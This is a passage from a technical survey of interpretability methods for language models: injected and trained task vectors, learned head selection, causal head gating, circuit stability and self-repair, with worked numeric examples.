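SITE's coefficients, like sigmoid gates, can settle at intermediate values. In *Finding Visual Task Vectors*, Hojel, Bai and colleagues (2024) developed another approach for a model that completes a grid of pictures after seeing one worked example. Their method keeps each choice either on or off and learns the probability that it is on.

*Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Huang, Mitra and colleagues, 2024) adapted this search to models that take both images and text. These models quickly run out of room for examples. In Qwen-VL, each image takes up 256 of the context's 8,192 tokens, so 32 images fill it. The paper's method, MTV, averages each head's last-token activation over 100 prompts with four examples each, condensing 400 examples into one vector per head. It chooses the heads using another 100 examples, in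 the format of the task the model will eventually face.

Each head has a probability $p_h = \sigma(\theta_h)$ of selection. For every example, MTV draws 32 random sets of heads, overwrites the heads in each set completely, and records the loss on the first token of the answer. To turn these losses into an update, it uses REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 1992. If $\lambda$ is the drawn set, with $\lambda_h = 1$ for a selected head and 0 otherwise, then

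$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\lambda)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\lambda)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\lambda)\big].$$

Huang and colleagues leave the log-probability factor out of their printed algorithm, but Hojel and colleagues give the identity. Because the heads are drawn independently, the factor for head $h$ is $\lambda_h - p_h$, which is positive if the head was on and negative if it was off.

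A head with $p_h = 0.5$ might be on in one draw, with a loss of 1, and off in a second, with a loss of 3. The estimated gradient is then the average of $1 \times 0.5$ and $3 \times (-0.5)$, which is $-0.5$. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so $\theta_h$ rises, and a plain step of size 0.1 raises the head's probability of being on from 50% to about 51%.

REINFORCE needs only the loss of each run, not its gradient through the model. It therefore works with real on/off patches and avoids the straight-line approximation, and its gradient estimates are correct on average. These estimates are noisy because all the heads that were on in a successful draw share the credit, including those that contributed nothing. SITE avoids this sharing because the gradient gives every head its own product of activation change and sensitivity. REINFORCE can separate the heads that helped from those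 that didn't only by averaging over many draws. With 32 draws and 1,024 heads that have no effect, about 50 heads would show a correlation with the loss stronger than 0.35 by chance. Hojel and colleagues ran their model 320 times per update for 600 updates, while MTV makes 100 updates of 32 runs each.

MTV adds more randomness at the end because it samples its final selection from the learned probabilities. A head with a probability of 0.6 is selected in six draws out of ten on average. Reading the selected set as a list of important heads hides this uncertainty, which the probabilities would show.

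The method improves performance. On VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, it raised Qwen-VL's score from 35.2% to 45.6%, slightly above the 44.3% from eight examples in the prompt but below the 49.8% from 25. VILA-1.5-8B rose from 28.0% to 55.2%. The method also works on text alone. With it, Llama 3 8B translated 76.7% of English words into Spanish correctly, compared with 65.2% with a ten-example prompt.

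It is less clear how much of this gain comes from the stored examples. When Huang and colleagues took the activations from a single four-example prompt instead of averaging over 100 prompts, VILA-1.5-8B did slightly better on VizWiz, at 57.4%, and about as well on OK-VQA, a set of image questions that require outside knowledge. Choosing the heads also uses labelled examples that an ordinary four-example prompt doesn't include. Much of the gain may therefore come from fitting the selection to the task and its answer format.

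### Measuring the places and learning the contents

Ma, Gou and colleagues (2025) report in *Where and What Matters* that repeated MTV runs don't consistently select the same heads, and that some of the selected heads hardly affect the output. Their method, STV, measures sensitivity to choose where to inject and uses reinforcement learning only to choose what to inject.

For each head they compare the activation on a query with worked examples, $A_c$, and without them, $A_q$, and average the size of the difference over $T$ queries:

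$$\bar\Delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big\lVert A_{c_i} - A_{q_i}\big\rVert_2.$$

The method keeps the 64 heads with the largest values. This step uses no training and no correct answers for the queries. The pattern of large values looked similar with 100 and 500 samples, but it differed between tasks and between models.

For each chosen head, STV sorts the activations from prompts with examples into 16 clusters and stores the centre of each. REINFORCE then learns which centre to inject. Ma and colleagues subtract a running average from the reward, which removes one source of noise. Without that correction, a head that happened to be on in 20 of 32 equally good draws would become less likely to be selected, because every loss is positive. At the end, they also choose the most probable centre for each head instead of drawing one at random.

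With four-example prompts, STV reached 58.3% on VizWiz with Qwen-VL, against MTV's 45.6%. The gap narrows when MTV gets more examples; Huang and colleagues reported 56.4% with 25 per prompt. On OK-VQA, STV's 61.9% is no better than the 62.0% that Huang and colleagues report for MTV, although Ma and colleagues list MTV at 60.5%. Ma and colleagues attribute 14.0 points of the VizWiz gain to choosing where to inject and 9.1 to choosing what to inject. That analysis used 300 heads, while they specify 64 for the main experiments, and accuracy fell sharply when they overwrote more than 300.

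SITE's gradient depends on both the size of the change and how strongly the loss responds to it, but STV's choice of places leaves out the loss's response. A head may therefore rank high in STV because it changes a lot when the prompt is longer or has a different layout, even if that change doesn't help with the answer. A head that changes little would rank low, even if the output is very sensitive to it. STV's ranking is thus more direct evidence of where examples alter the computation, while SITE's coefficients are more direct evidence of where replacing an activation improves the answer.

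### From accuracy to relevance

SITE and MTV train their selections only to raise the probability of the correct answer once the chosen activations are in place. Researchers describe the chosen heads as relevant to the task. In *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning*, for example, Ngong, Reza and Near (2026) add noise to MTV's averages to protect the people whose images went into them. They state that the averages must go into "task-relevant" heads, and they find those heads by training a mask with REINFORCE to maximise task performance.

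Some evidence supports a link between the two. Park and colleagues found that patching only the heads with high coefficients raised accuracy while patching the others lowered it, and that selections from dissimilar tasks often worked badly. Huang and colleagues took the heads selected on VizWiz and used them for OK-VQA, with averages from OK-VQA. VILA-1.5-8B then scored 38.3%, compared with 40.6% using heads selected for OK-VQA and 32.8% without injection. The selection therefore transferred at least partly between these two tasks, which both involve questions about images.

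Different sets of heads can give high accuracy. Park and colleagues also trained SITE with access to only a third of the layers at a time. On the 57 short tasks, it reached 81.5% with the first third, 84.9% with the middle third and 44.4% with the last third, compared with 90.0% with all layers. The selections from the first and middle thirds share no heads, yet each beat the ten-example prompt. Injecting into either set is therefore enough to trigger the tasks in an otherwise intact model, so it isn't necessary to inject into any particular one of them.

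An injection can also be useful without containing information about the task. When Park and colleagues replaced the task embeddings with fixed random vectors and trained only the coefficients, accuracy on the same tasks was still 82.9%. Real embeddings scored seven points higher, so their content does help. But the random vectors contained no information from any example, so a high coefficient in that experiment could only mean that pushing the head's output towards an arbitrary vector made the right answer more likely.

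## What can a trained injected vector say about the model's components?

SITE learns where to inject and takes the content of the injection from the model's own activations. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, do the reverse. They fix the place, usually the last token of a zero-shot prompt at a single layer, and train the content. Gradient descent adjusts a vector $\theta$, which they add to the hidden state there, to minimise

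$$-\log p(y \mid x, \theta),$$

where $x$ is the query and $y$ the correct answer. In Llama 3.1 8B the vector has 4,096 numbers, and training takes at most ten rounds of 100 examples.

Because the injected vector $\theta$ is the same for every query, it can't contain the answer to any particular one. It can only supply what the task's queries have in common, and the rest of the model has to combine this with each query. This makes $\theta$ useful for attribution, because researchers can train it and then ask which later components use it.

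The test covered seven tasks: naming capitals, capitalising a first letter, giving antonyms and four kinds of text classification. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 83.5% with the trained vector at layer 16 of 32, compared with slightly under 80% with eight examples in the prompt. Vectors extracted from the model did much worse at the same layer. A function vector reached 37.3%, and the difference between the hidden states of a prompt with examples and a zero-shot prompt reached 37.8%. Training searches all possible vectors for one that produces correct answers, rather than copying what the model computes.

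### Which later heads use the vector?

A vector added at the last position $N$ reaches a later head through the head's value matrix. If the attention weights and normalisation stay fixed, the head's output changes by

$$\Delta a_{k,j} = A_{N,N}\, W_O W_V\, \theta.$$

A head that pays little attention to the last position has a small $A_{N,N}$ and hardly picks up the vector, whatever its matrices are.

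Yang and colleagues tested how much of the effect passes through these matrices. They left out the attention weights, summed $W_O W_V \theta$ over all later heads, rescaled the sum to the length of $\theta$ and injected it at the original layer in place of $\theta$. In Llama 3.1 8B, this reconstruction restored much of the accuracy gain. It also worked in four of seven other models but failed in Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 70B.

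Even when the reconstruction works, it doesn't isolate a route through the heads, because the later heads and MLPs all process the new vector again. The result mainly shows that the heads' matrices turn one working task vector into another. A stricter test would let $\theta$ change only the heads' outputs and hold the MLPs' outputs at the values they have without the injection.

The comparison with MLPs is also weak. Yang and colleagues passed $\theta$ alone through each later MLP and summed the outputs, and the sum recovered far less of the gain. But an MLP is nonlinear, so its output for $\theta$ alone may be very different from the change in its output when $\theta$ is added to a real hidden state.

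Their ablation experiment is more direct. They gave every head after the injection layer a saliency score,

$$|a'| \cdot \left|\frac{\partial p(y)}{\partial a'}\right|,$$

where $a'$ is the head's output at the last position with the vector in place. The top 10%, roughly 50 heads in Llama 3.1 8B, are the "key heads". Setting their outputs to zero lowered accuracy far more than doing the same to a random 10% of heads, and this held in all eight models.

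The model therefore needs the key heads to do the task with the injected vector, but some of them may not use the vector, because the score depends on a head's whole output rather than on the change the vector makes to it. A head that detects the tone of a film review could score highly, and ablating it would harm sentiment classification, even if $\theta$ had no effect on the head. Replacing $a'$ in the first factor with $a' - a$, where $a$ is the output without the injection, would bring the score closer to attribution patching and exclude such heads.

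In every model, the key heads clustered just after the injection layer, and five of the eight models had a second cluster near the end. The key heads also attended more to the final tokens than random heads did, which the factor $A_{N,N}$ would lead us to expect when the vector is injected at the last token. The location of the first cluster may also depend on injecting at layer 16. If injecting at layer 8 moved that cluster to layers 9 and 10, the list of key heads would show how the model processes an injected vector rather than where it normally handles the task.

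### From the injection to the answer

Yang and colleagues also followed the vector through the remaining layers, using SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews to classify as positive or negative. They fitted a matrix $W$ that predicts the change in the final hidden state from the injected vector. To have enough variety for the fit, they injected many noisy copies of $\theta$. They then split the matrix into two factors,

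$$W = Q\,\Sigma,$$

where $\Sigma$ stretches a vector along perpendicular axes and $Q$ rotates it.

The rotation is large for vectors injected early and turns them towards the output directions of the label words. It shrinks with depth, and stretching accounts for most of the effect on late vectors. The vocabulary tokens nearest to the vectors are consistent with this. In Llama 3 8B, the layer 8 vector is closest to fragments such as "tring" and "erk", while the layer 24 vector is closest to "positive" and "negative". In Llama 3.1 8B, early vectors decode to task-related words after $Q$ rotates them.

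Any square matrix can be split this way, so the rotation is meaningful only if the linear fit is good. To check the fit, they used $W$ to construct a vector that should raise the logits of "positive" and "negative" together. At most layers, injecting this vector gave about the same accuracy as injecting the trained one. As with SITE on ANLI, such a vector can make the model answer with one of the labels without helping it choose the correct one.

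A transfer experiment also suggests that trained vectors partly encode answer labels. SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, with the answers "true", "maybe" and "false". Yang and colleagues applied the vector trained on SNLI to the six other tasks. It scored 46.2% on RTE, a similar task with the answers "true" and "false", and at most 1.3% on the other five. Random guessing between RTE's two labels would score about 50%, so the 46.2% is evidence that the vector transfers the labels, but not that it transfers any skill at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

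Labels can't be the whole explanation, because the antonym and capital tasks have too many possible answers for a vector to work by favouring a few words. Yang and colleagues also added a vector for translating English into French to one for turning masculine nouns into feminine ones. Injecting the sum made the model turn words like "actor" into "actrice" more accurately than a prompt with examples did.

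### What a sweep over layers can show

Researchers often inject a vector at each layer in turn and plot the accuracy. With extracted vectors, accuracy collapses beyond a certain depth, and earlier researchers proposed that later layers can no longer use a task vector. Trained vectors become less effective with depth but still work in late layers, so Yang and colleagues reject the proposed threshold.

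It would be just as wrong to conclude that the late layers perform the task. After the last layer, and ignoring normalisation, the logits are

$$W_U(h+\theta) = W_U h + W_U\theta,$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that converts hidden states into logits. The vector gives each token a fixed bonus that doesn't depend on the query. Suppose that for a favourable review the logits are 12 for "The", 9 for "positive" and 7 for "negative". A bonus of 5 for both labels lifts "positive" to 14, and the model answers correctly. The injection works at this point, but the earlier layers had already ranked the labels.

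Success at an early layer is weak evidence about that layer, because all the layers above it can process the vector. Success at any layer $\ell$ shows that the later layers can combine some vector with the query to produce the right answer. It doesn't show that the model would write a similar vector there when given examples. The same is true of token positions. A vector trained for the fourth token of the prompt reached 78.4%, while extracted vectors scored below 3% there.

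An injection can also fail at a layer where the relevant information is present. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) computed a vector for each answer by taking the average hidden state on prompts with that answer and subtracting the average on prompts with other answers. One task was to continue sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, a small trained network could recover the next item from the hidden state at layer 5 with over 90% accuracy. The model's own output matrix recovered nothing before layer 18. Injecting the answer vectors had no effect at the middle layer but worked at late layers.

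The small network may have worked out some of the answers itself, so layer 5 is not necessarily where the model works them out. Still, Billa's vectors work when injected at late layers and fail at earlier ones, whereas extracted task vectors fail at late layers. The results of a layer sweep therefore depend on the kind of vector as well as the model.

Not every task has a single right layer. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers from scratch on tasks such as linear regression. Task vectors formed, but in deeper models the task information appeared to spread over several layers. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, define a task vector as the limit that a task's average hidden state approaches, relative to the average over all tasks, as the context grows.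 They describe a task, involving hidden strings of brackets, that has no such vector. A sweep with trained vectors has a highest point in any model, so the peak alone does not show that the model stores the task in one place.

### One vector per layer for mathematical reasoning

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used such a sweep to study an ability that models gain from reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics problems. Instead of retraining the weights, they trained one vector at one layer with the same kind of reward for correct final answers, and added it at every token position. They repeated this for each layer. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 28 layers numbered from 0, the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks were:

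| What the researchers trained | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3 |
| A vector at layer 0 | 35.1 |
| A vector at layer 16 | 40.1 |
| A vector at layer 27 | 29.4 |
| Vectors at all layers together | 42.9 |
| All of the model's weights | 43.8 |

A single vector injected at the first layer recovers about 70% of the gain from full training, and one at layer 16 recovers nearly 90%. Injection works at almost every layer, so success at one layer does not show that the ability is located there. Vectors at layers 23 and 24 scored only about 21%, but Sinii and colleagues traced the drop to a normalisation step in layer 25, so it is not evidence about where the model reasons.

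Some of the gain from full training may come from less random output rather than better reasoning. The scores in the table come from sampling tokens at random according to their probabilities. When the untrained model always picked its most probable token instead, it scored 24.8%, so reduced randomness accounts for up to a third of the improvement.

The vector at the last layer mostly raises the probability of "To" as the first word of the solution. Appending "To" to the prompt of the untrained model improved its score by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. No layer comes after this vector, so its benefit comes from changing the text, which the unmodified layers continue better once the solution has begun with "To". In Llama 3.1 8B, the favoured word was "Step", and the last-layer vector had a weaker effect.

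At layer 26 of the Qwen model, one more layer remains to process the vector. Skipping that layer's attention step kept over half of the vector's gain, and feeding the vector to the value matrix of a single head restored the rest. This looks like an attribution to that head, but the head's attention plays no part in it. The vector $s$ is present at every position and the attention weights add up to 1, so, apart from normalisation,

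$$W_O\sum_{t\le i} A_{i,t} W_V(h_t+s) = W_O\sum_{t\le i} A_{i,t} W_V h_t + W_O W_V s.$$

The head adds the same vector $W_O W_V s$ wherever it attends. Sinii and colleagues also trained a vector that is added after the attention step, bypassing every head in the layer, and it performed equally well. So although the first vector can take effect through the head, a different vector can achieve the same performance without using it.

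An early vector's effect at a later layer was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained for that layer, so the early vector doesn't simply turn into the later ones as it passes through the model. Training at different layers therefore produces different solutions, even though all but the last-layer vector shift the final hidden state in similar directions.

Training all the layers' vectors together gives better results but makes it harder to credit any one layer. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and raised its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 66.0% to 87.2%, the same level that full RL training reached. (In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), vectors trained this way for an image generator outperformed RL.) They then looked up the words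 closest to each vector and found programming terms at layer 2, words about correctness at layer 17 and connectives such as "because" at layer 30. These may not be stages of reasoning, because, as they caution, the method does not account for what later layers do to the vector. The rotation that Yang and colleagues measured supports that caution, particularly at layer 2.

### LoFiT: ranking heads before training offsets

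A vector in the residual stream belongs to a layer. To get down to individual heads, Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LOFIT*, had earlier combined learned selection with learned injection. Their method has two stages:

1. Each head gets a vector of scaling factors $A$, which changes its activation from $z$ to $(1+A)\odot z$, where $\odot$ multiplies number by number. An $L_1$ penalty on the size of the factors keeps most of them near zero. The heads with the largest $\lVert A\rVert$ rank highest, whether the factors strengthen or weaken them.
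2. The method discards the scaling factors and trains an offset vector $v$ for each of the top 3% to 10% of heads, so that $z$ becomes $z+v$ at every position.

Yin and colleagues tested whether the ranking matters by training offsets at heads chosen in other ways. The three tasks involved answering questions that invite common misconceptions, reasoning from counterfactual statements and working out family relationships. Averaged over these tasks and three models, with 3% of heads, the accuracies were:

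| How they chose the heads | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Size of the scaling factors (LoFiT) | 73.4 |
| Accuracy of a classifier trained on each head's activations | 71.9 |
| Size of offsets trained at all heads | 69.9 |
| At random | 69.4 |

The heads LoFiT selects give the best results, four points above random heads. But the models average about 38% on the same measures without training, so training offsets at random heads provides nearly nine tenths of LoFiT's gain.

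The reason is probably that an offset doesn't depend on what its head computes. Since

$$W_O(z+v) = W_O z + W_O v,$$

it simply adds a fixed vector $W_O v$ to the residual stream. All the offsets in a layer add up to a single injected vector, and the choice of heads only limits the directions it can take.

On the misconception and counterfactual questions, offsets worked significantly better in heads selected for the same task than in heads selected for another task, by as much as ten points. In Llama 2 13B, heads selected for another task sometimes did worse than random ones on the misconception questions. On family relationships, it made little difference which task the heads were selected for. The ranking of heads is therefore partly task-specific, but the test measures where an offset is useful, not which heads the unmodified model relies on.

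In *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025) criticise LoFiT for choosing heads by scaling and then training offsets, a different operation. Their method, JoLA, gives each head a scaling vector and an offset, each with its own hard concrete gate, and trains everything together. With 200 training examples per task, it brought Llama 3.1 8B to 70.6% on commonsense questions, compared with 56.2% for LoFiT and 53.7% for the untrained model. These scores are averages over five settings of each method, so needing careful tuning also lowers a method's score.

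The mismatch between LoFiT's two stages may not be what limits LoFiT. Yin and colleagues also tried choosing heads by the size of their offsets, which uses the same operation in both stages, and this was barely better than choosing at random. They suggest that scaling is less prone to overfitting because it can only strengthen or weaken what a head already produces. The same restriction makes scaling factors better evidence for attribution than offsets. Scaling has no effect on a head whose activation is zero, whereas an offset can enter the residual stream through any head, including one that contributes nothing to the task.

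## What does a head's learned coefficient measure?

A gate or scaling factor can only act on what its head already computes, but its learned value also depends on all the other heads. A model small enough to solve by hand shows this dependence.

### A model with four heads

Suppose a model has four heads. Heads A and B are redundant, so either can do the task alone and having both adds nothing. C does harm and D does nothing. With gates $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either 0 or 1, the model's score is

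$$s = \min(1,\ a+b) - 0.5\,c.$$

With every head on, the score is 0.5. Ablating C raises it to 1. Ablating A or B alone leaves it at 0.5, because the other still supplies the full point. Ablating D, the idle head, also has no effect, so one-at-a-time ablation can't distinguish A and B from D. Their contribution shows only when both are ablated together, which lowers the score to −0.5.

Six of the 16 possible masks reach the maximum score of 1. They all switch C off and keep at least one of A and B, and D can be on or off. The choice among them therefore depends on the penalty. If each open gate lowers the total by 0.1, keeping only A or only B gives 0.9, and keeping both gives 0.8. Since A alone and B alone tie for best, which one is kept depends on the starting values or the order of the training examples. If each open gate instead adds 0.1, the best mask keeps A, B and D, for a total of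 1.3.

These are the two fits of causal head gating, with $G^-$ from the push towards removal and $G^+$ from the push towards retention. The roles follow from the scores given earlier:

| Head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ if A survives | Role | $G^-$ if B survives | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | Facilitating | 0 | Irrelevant |
| B | 1 | 0 | Irrelevant | 1 | Facilitating |
| C | 0 | 0 | Interfering | 0 | Interfering |
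| D | 1 | 0 | Irrelevant | 0 | Irrelevant |

In a run where A survives, B gets the same values as D, although B could do the whole task by itself. Starting both fits from the same unpenalised gates doesn't fix this, because if the unpenalised fit happens to end with A on and B off, swapping them wouldn't improve the removal fit's objective.

Repeating the fit helps. If chance picks the survivor each time, each head will be facilitating in at least one of ten runs but not in all ten, except in about one case in 500. Each head's score will average about 0.5, so the two could easily be mistaken for two moderately useful heads. To see that exactly one of them survives each run, the two heads have to be compared run by run.

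The tie remains when gates can take any value between 0 and 1. If the penalty is proportional to the sum of the gates, every split with $a+b=1$ does equally well, including 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.5 and 0.5. If a fit ends at 0.5 for each, a rule that keeps only gates above 0.5 would delete both heads, and the model would lose the ability.

### Why the value is conditional

The effect of switching on head $h$ when the set $S$ of other heads is already on is

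$$\Delta_h(S) = s(S\cup\{h\}) - s(S).$$

A's contribution is 1 when B is off and 0 when B is on, so no single number describes it. Gradient descent adjusts A's gate according to A's effect alongside the heads whose gates are open at that point in training, so the gate's final value depends on those heads as well as on A.

A head with no effect can have a high coefficient, as D does in $G^+$. A low coefficient is ambiguous too, since B's gate in $G^-$ can close merely because A filled the same role first. Only C and D have the same role in every run, because their effects, −0.5 and 0, don't depend on the other gates.

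### Half of all heads in SITE

SITE, which learns how far to replace each head's activation with a stored task embedding, has no penalty to separate useful heads from idle ones. Its coefficients all start at 0.5. If we treat the toy model's four gates as these coefficients, its score starts at 0.75. Lowering $c$ improves the score, but raising $a$ or $b$ doesn't, because together they already reach the maximum. The coefficients for A and B would stay at 0.5, the same value as for the idle head D.

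A real loss is never perfectly flat, so the coefficients do move in practice. Park and colleagues train them with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's recent size. A gradient that keeps the same sign therefore moves a logit by about the learning rate at every update, even if the gradient is weak. At SITE's learning rate of 0.2, twenty such updates take a logit from 0 to 4 and the coefficient from 0.5 to 0.98. A head with a tiny but consistent benefit can reach 0.98 as quickly as a head the task depends on.

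Noise would also move the logits. Over 400 updates in random directions, a logit would typically drift $0.2\times\sqrt{400} = 4$ from zero, or somewhat less because the gradient weakens as the sigmoid flattens. The coefficients of many idle heads would then end up close to 0 or 1, with about half above 0.5. Park and colleagues report much the same pattern for real heads, with near-binary values and about half of the 1,024 heads above 0.5. This estimate is rough, but it means the pattern is not evidence that the task involves 500 heads.

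The selection as a whole is clearly not noise. Park and colleagues rounded the coefficients and fully patched only the heads above 0.5, which gave 88.9% on the 57 short tasks. Patching only the others gave 3.7%, below the 9.9% the model scores with no patching. But this compares two groups of roughly 500 heads each. The first group could include any number of heads that contribute nothing without its score dropping, so the result doesn't show that any particular head is relevant.

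### What changes with the seed

Nam and colleagues fitted causal head gating with ten seeds per model and task, so their results show how much of this ambiguity occurs in practice. Across all tasks, 84% of heads scored at least 0.5 for facilitation or interference in at least one run. Far fewer kept a role in every run. The shares of facilitating heads, with the ranges covering the four Llama models, were:

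| Task | Average over runs and models | In all ten runs | In at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6% | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% |
| Common sense | 27.4% | 3.0–4.5%; 18.7% in Llama 3.1 8B | 57–75% |
| Mathematics | 52.6% | 18–38% | 74–81% |

If every run picked the same quarter of the heads, all three figures in the syntax row would be about 26%. If every run picked a quarter at random, almost no head would be facilitating in all ten runs, and about 95% would be facilitating in at least one. The actual figures lie between these two cases, which suggests that each run draws a different selection from a pool of candidate heads.

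The heads selected for mathematics look more stable across runs, which Nam and colleagues interpret as more rigid circuitry. Part of the difference arises because more heads are selected on average, leaving fewer to swap in. But if each run selected 52.6% of heads at random, only about 0.2% of heads would be selected in all ten runs, so the size of the selection doesn't explain most of the stability.

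Some heads facilitate syntax in one fit and interfere with it in another. In every model, the share of heads that facilitated syntax at least once and the share that interfered with it at least once add up to between 119% and 129%, so at least 19% to 29% of heads, depending on the model, must have had both roles. Redundancy alone can't cause this, because it turns a facilitating head into an irrelevant one. A head's effect would have to change sign, which might happen if it writes a signal that one particular later head can use but that interferes with syntax when the later head is off. Some fits may also have stopped before the gates settled.

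Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sufficient sets of heads with little overlap, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. So when they compare gating with patching, they use each head's highest facilitation score over 10 or 20 runs. In the toy model, this rule would correctly pick out both A and B. The rule is lenient on real data, where it would label about 70% of heads as facilitating for syntax.

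### Does a behaviour have one circuit?

Runs with different seeds could give different results because the optimiser is unreliable or because several answers are equally good. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for the second case in a network small enough to search completely. It has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's outputs without error and, on average, 535.8 valid ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates.

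They call this non-identifiability, a term from statistics for parameters that the data can't determine. In the toy model, six masks likewise all reach the maximum score, and they would remain tied with more prompts. As Méloux and colleagues point out, any explanation that works is enough if the goal is only to predict or control a network. But somebody who wants to know how the network computes its answer needs a further criterion for choosing one.

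Larger models add ordinary statistical noise. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, scored the edges of GPT-2 small, which are the connections that carry one component's output to another. An edge's score varied between prompts by about half its mean even with exact patching, and often by more than its mean with attribution patching. Averaging over prompts reduces this noise, but choosing a circuit requires a cut-off, and small changes in the averages can change which edges near it are included.

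The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits from random resamples of the same dataset had an average index of 0.56, which for two circuits of 100 edges each means about 72 in common. Changing the method's settings could reduce the overlap further. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, two variants of the method found circuits of 10 and 28 edges for a task about comparing years. The circuits shared only three edges, yet their error rates were 20% and 19%.

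This instability is what non-identifiability would produce, but as Méloux and colleagues note, it doesn't prove it, because better estimation might remove some of it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, show that some of it can indeed be removed. The usual refinement of attribution patching moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in $K$ small steps and multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient. They multiply each step's gradient by the change in that step:

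$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{k}\,(a_{k+1}-a_k).$$

Suppose that in the first of two steps, the gradient is 4 and the activation doesn't change. In the second, the activation rises by 1 but the gradient is 0. The change in activation never affected the output, so the new score is correctly 0, while the usual score is $1\times 2 = 2$. Circuits found with the new score overlapped across samples as much as those found with the usual score, or more.

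Another part of the variation comes from the model itself, so it remained. When Wu and colleagues computed a circuit for each prompt in a test of subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. A mask trained on a mixture of templates would average over these circuits and might not describe either group.

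### Different edges, same computation

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) offer a more reassuring reading in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Their main task is copying, where the model should predict "D" after a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C". They extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using tokens of different frequencies and three independent extractions per condition. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three extractions for the same condition. But a circuit's accuracy on another extraction's data was between 0.990 and 1.017 times its accuracy on its own data.

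Equal accuracy alone would not show that the circuits work in the same way, because A and B in the toy model are also perfectly interchangeable and might reach the answer by quite different routes. But Makou and colleagues have further evidence. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. When they swapped the hidden state at the last position between prompts with rare and common tokens, the output followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time in these models. And when they trained small transformers to use two different rules, the same procedure detected the difference.

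They conclude that the extractions sample from a class of equivalent circuits. On this view, the runs differ mostly in interchangeable details, and the underlying mechanism is stable. The evidence for this is good on copying tasks, and a smaller test on subject–verb agreement also supports it. These results don't justify assuming the same about the heads that causal head gating selects for mathematics, where the runs could differ in more than routing.

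The size of the shared core depends on how strictly one defines it. In the largest model, edges present in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. The toy model shows why, since the runs that keep A share no useful head with the runs that keep B. Even a majority rule can fail, because it would keep none of three redundant heads that each survive a third of the runs.

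Differences between circuits can also reflect real differences in behaviour, not just interchangeable detail. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) ranked the edges of Gemma 2 2B by importance for 64 kinds of addition problem, defined by the number of digits in each operand. The rankings formed about five groups, although some components were important in every group. Problems whose first number was longer fell into a different group from problems whose second number was longer, and the model's accuracy sometimes differed by more than 20 points between the two orders.

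### Self-repair

In the toy model, B does nothing new when A goes. In real models, later components often change their output after an ablation and make up for part of the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes how ablating one attention layer causes another to compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for individual heads. A head's direct effect is its own term in the sum that makes up the correct token's logit. They define

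$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5) = 0.3$. Researchers have found such repair in several families of models on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and it sometimes exceeded the head's lost contribution.

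Part of the model's compensation for a removed head, possibly 30%, comes from the final normalization rather than from other heads or MLPs. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final hidden state by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to shrink the hidden state, so the division magnifies what remains. For one head in a small model, on the tokens where it had its largest direct effects, this happened on every token with zero ablation and on 91% with resample ablation. Closing a head's gate is a zero ablation, so this effect applies in full.

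The rest may be less like repair than it looks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components already oppose the ablated one in the intact model. They varied the strength $\lambda$ of a component's signal about whether a statement is true, from 1 in the normal run through 0, where the signal is gone, to −1, where it is reversed. The contribution of a later component $r$ to the right answer followed a straight line,

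$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

If, for example, $\text{own}_r = 0.2$ and $\gamma_r = -0.3$, the component contributes −0.1 in the normal run and +0.2 once the signal is removed. It follows the same rule in both runs, even though it appears to compensate for the missing signal. Of 81 later components in four models, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues chose components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere. Where their account applies, the small effect of ablating a component is its true net contribution, because the intact model was already cancelling the rest.

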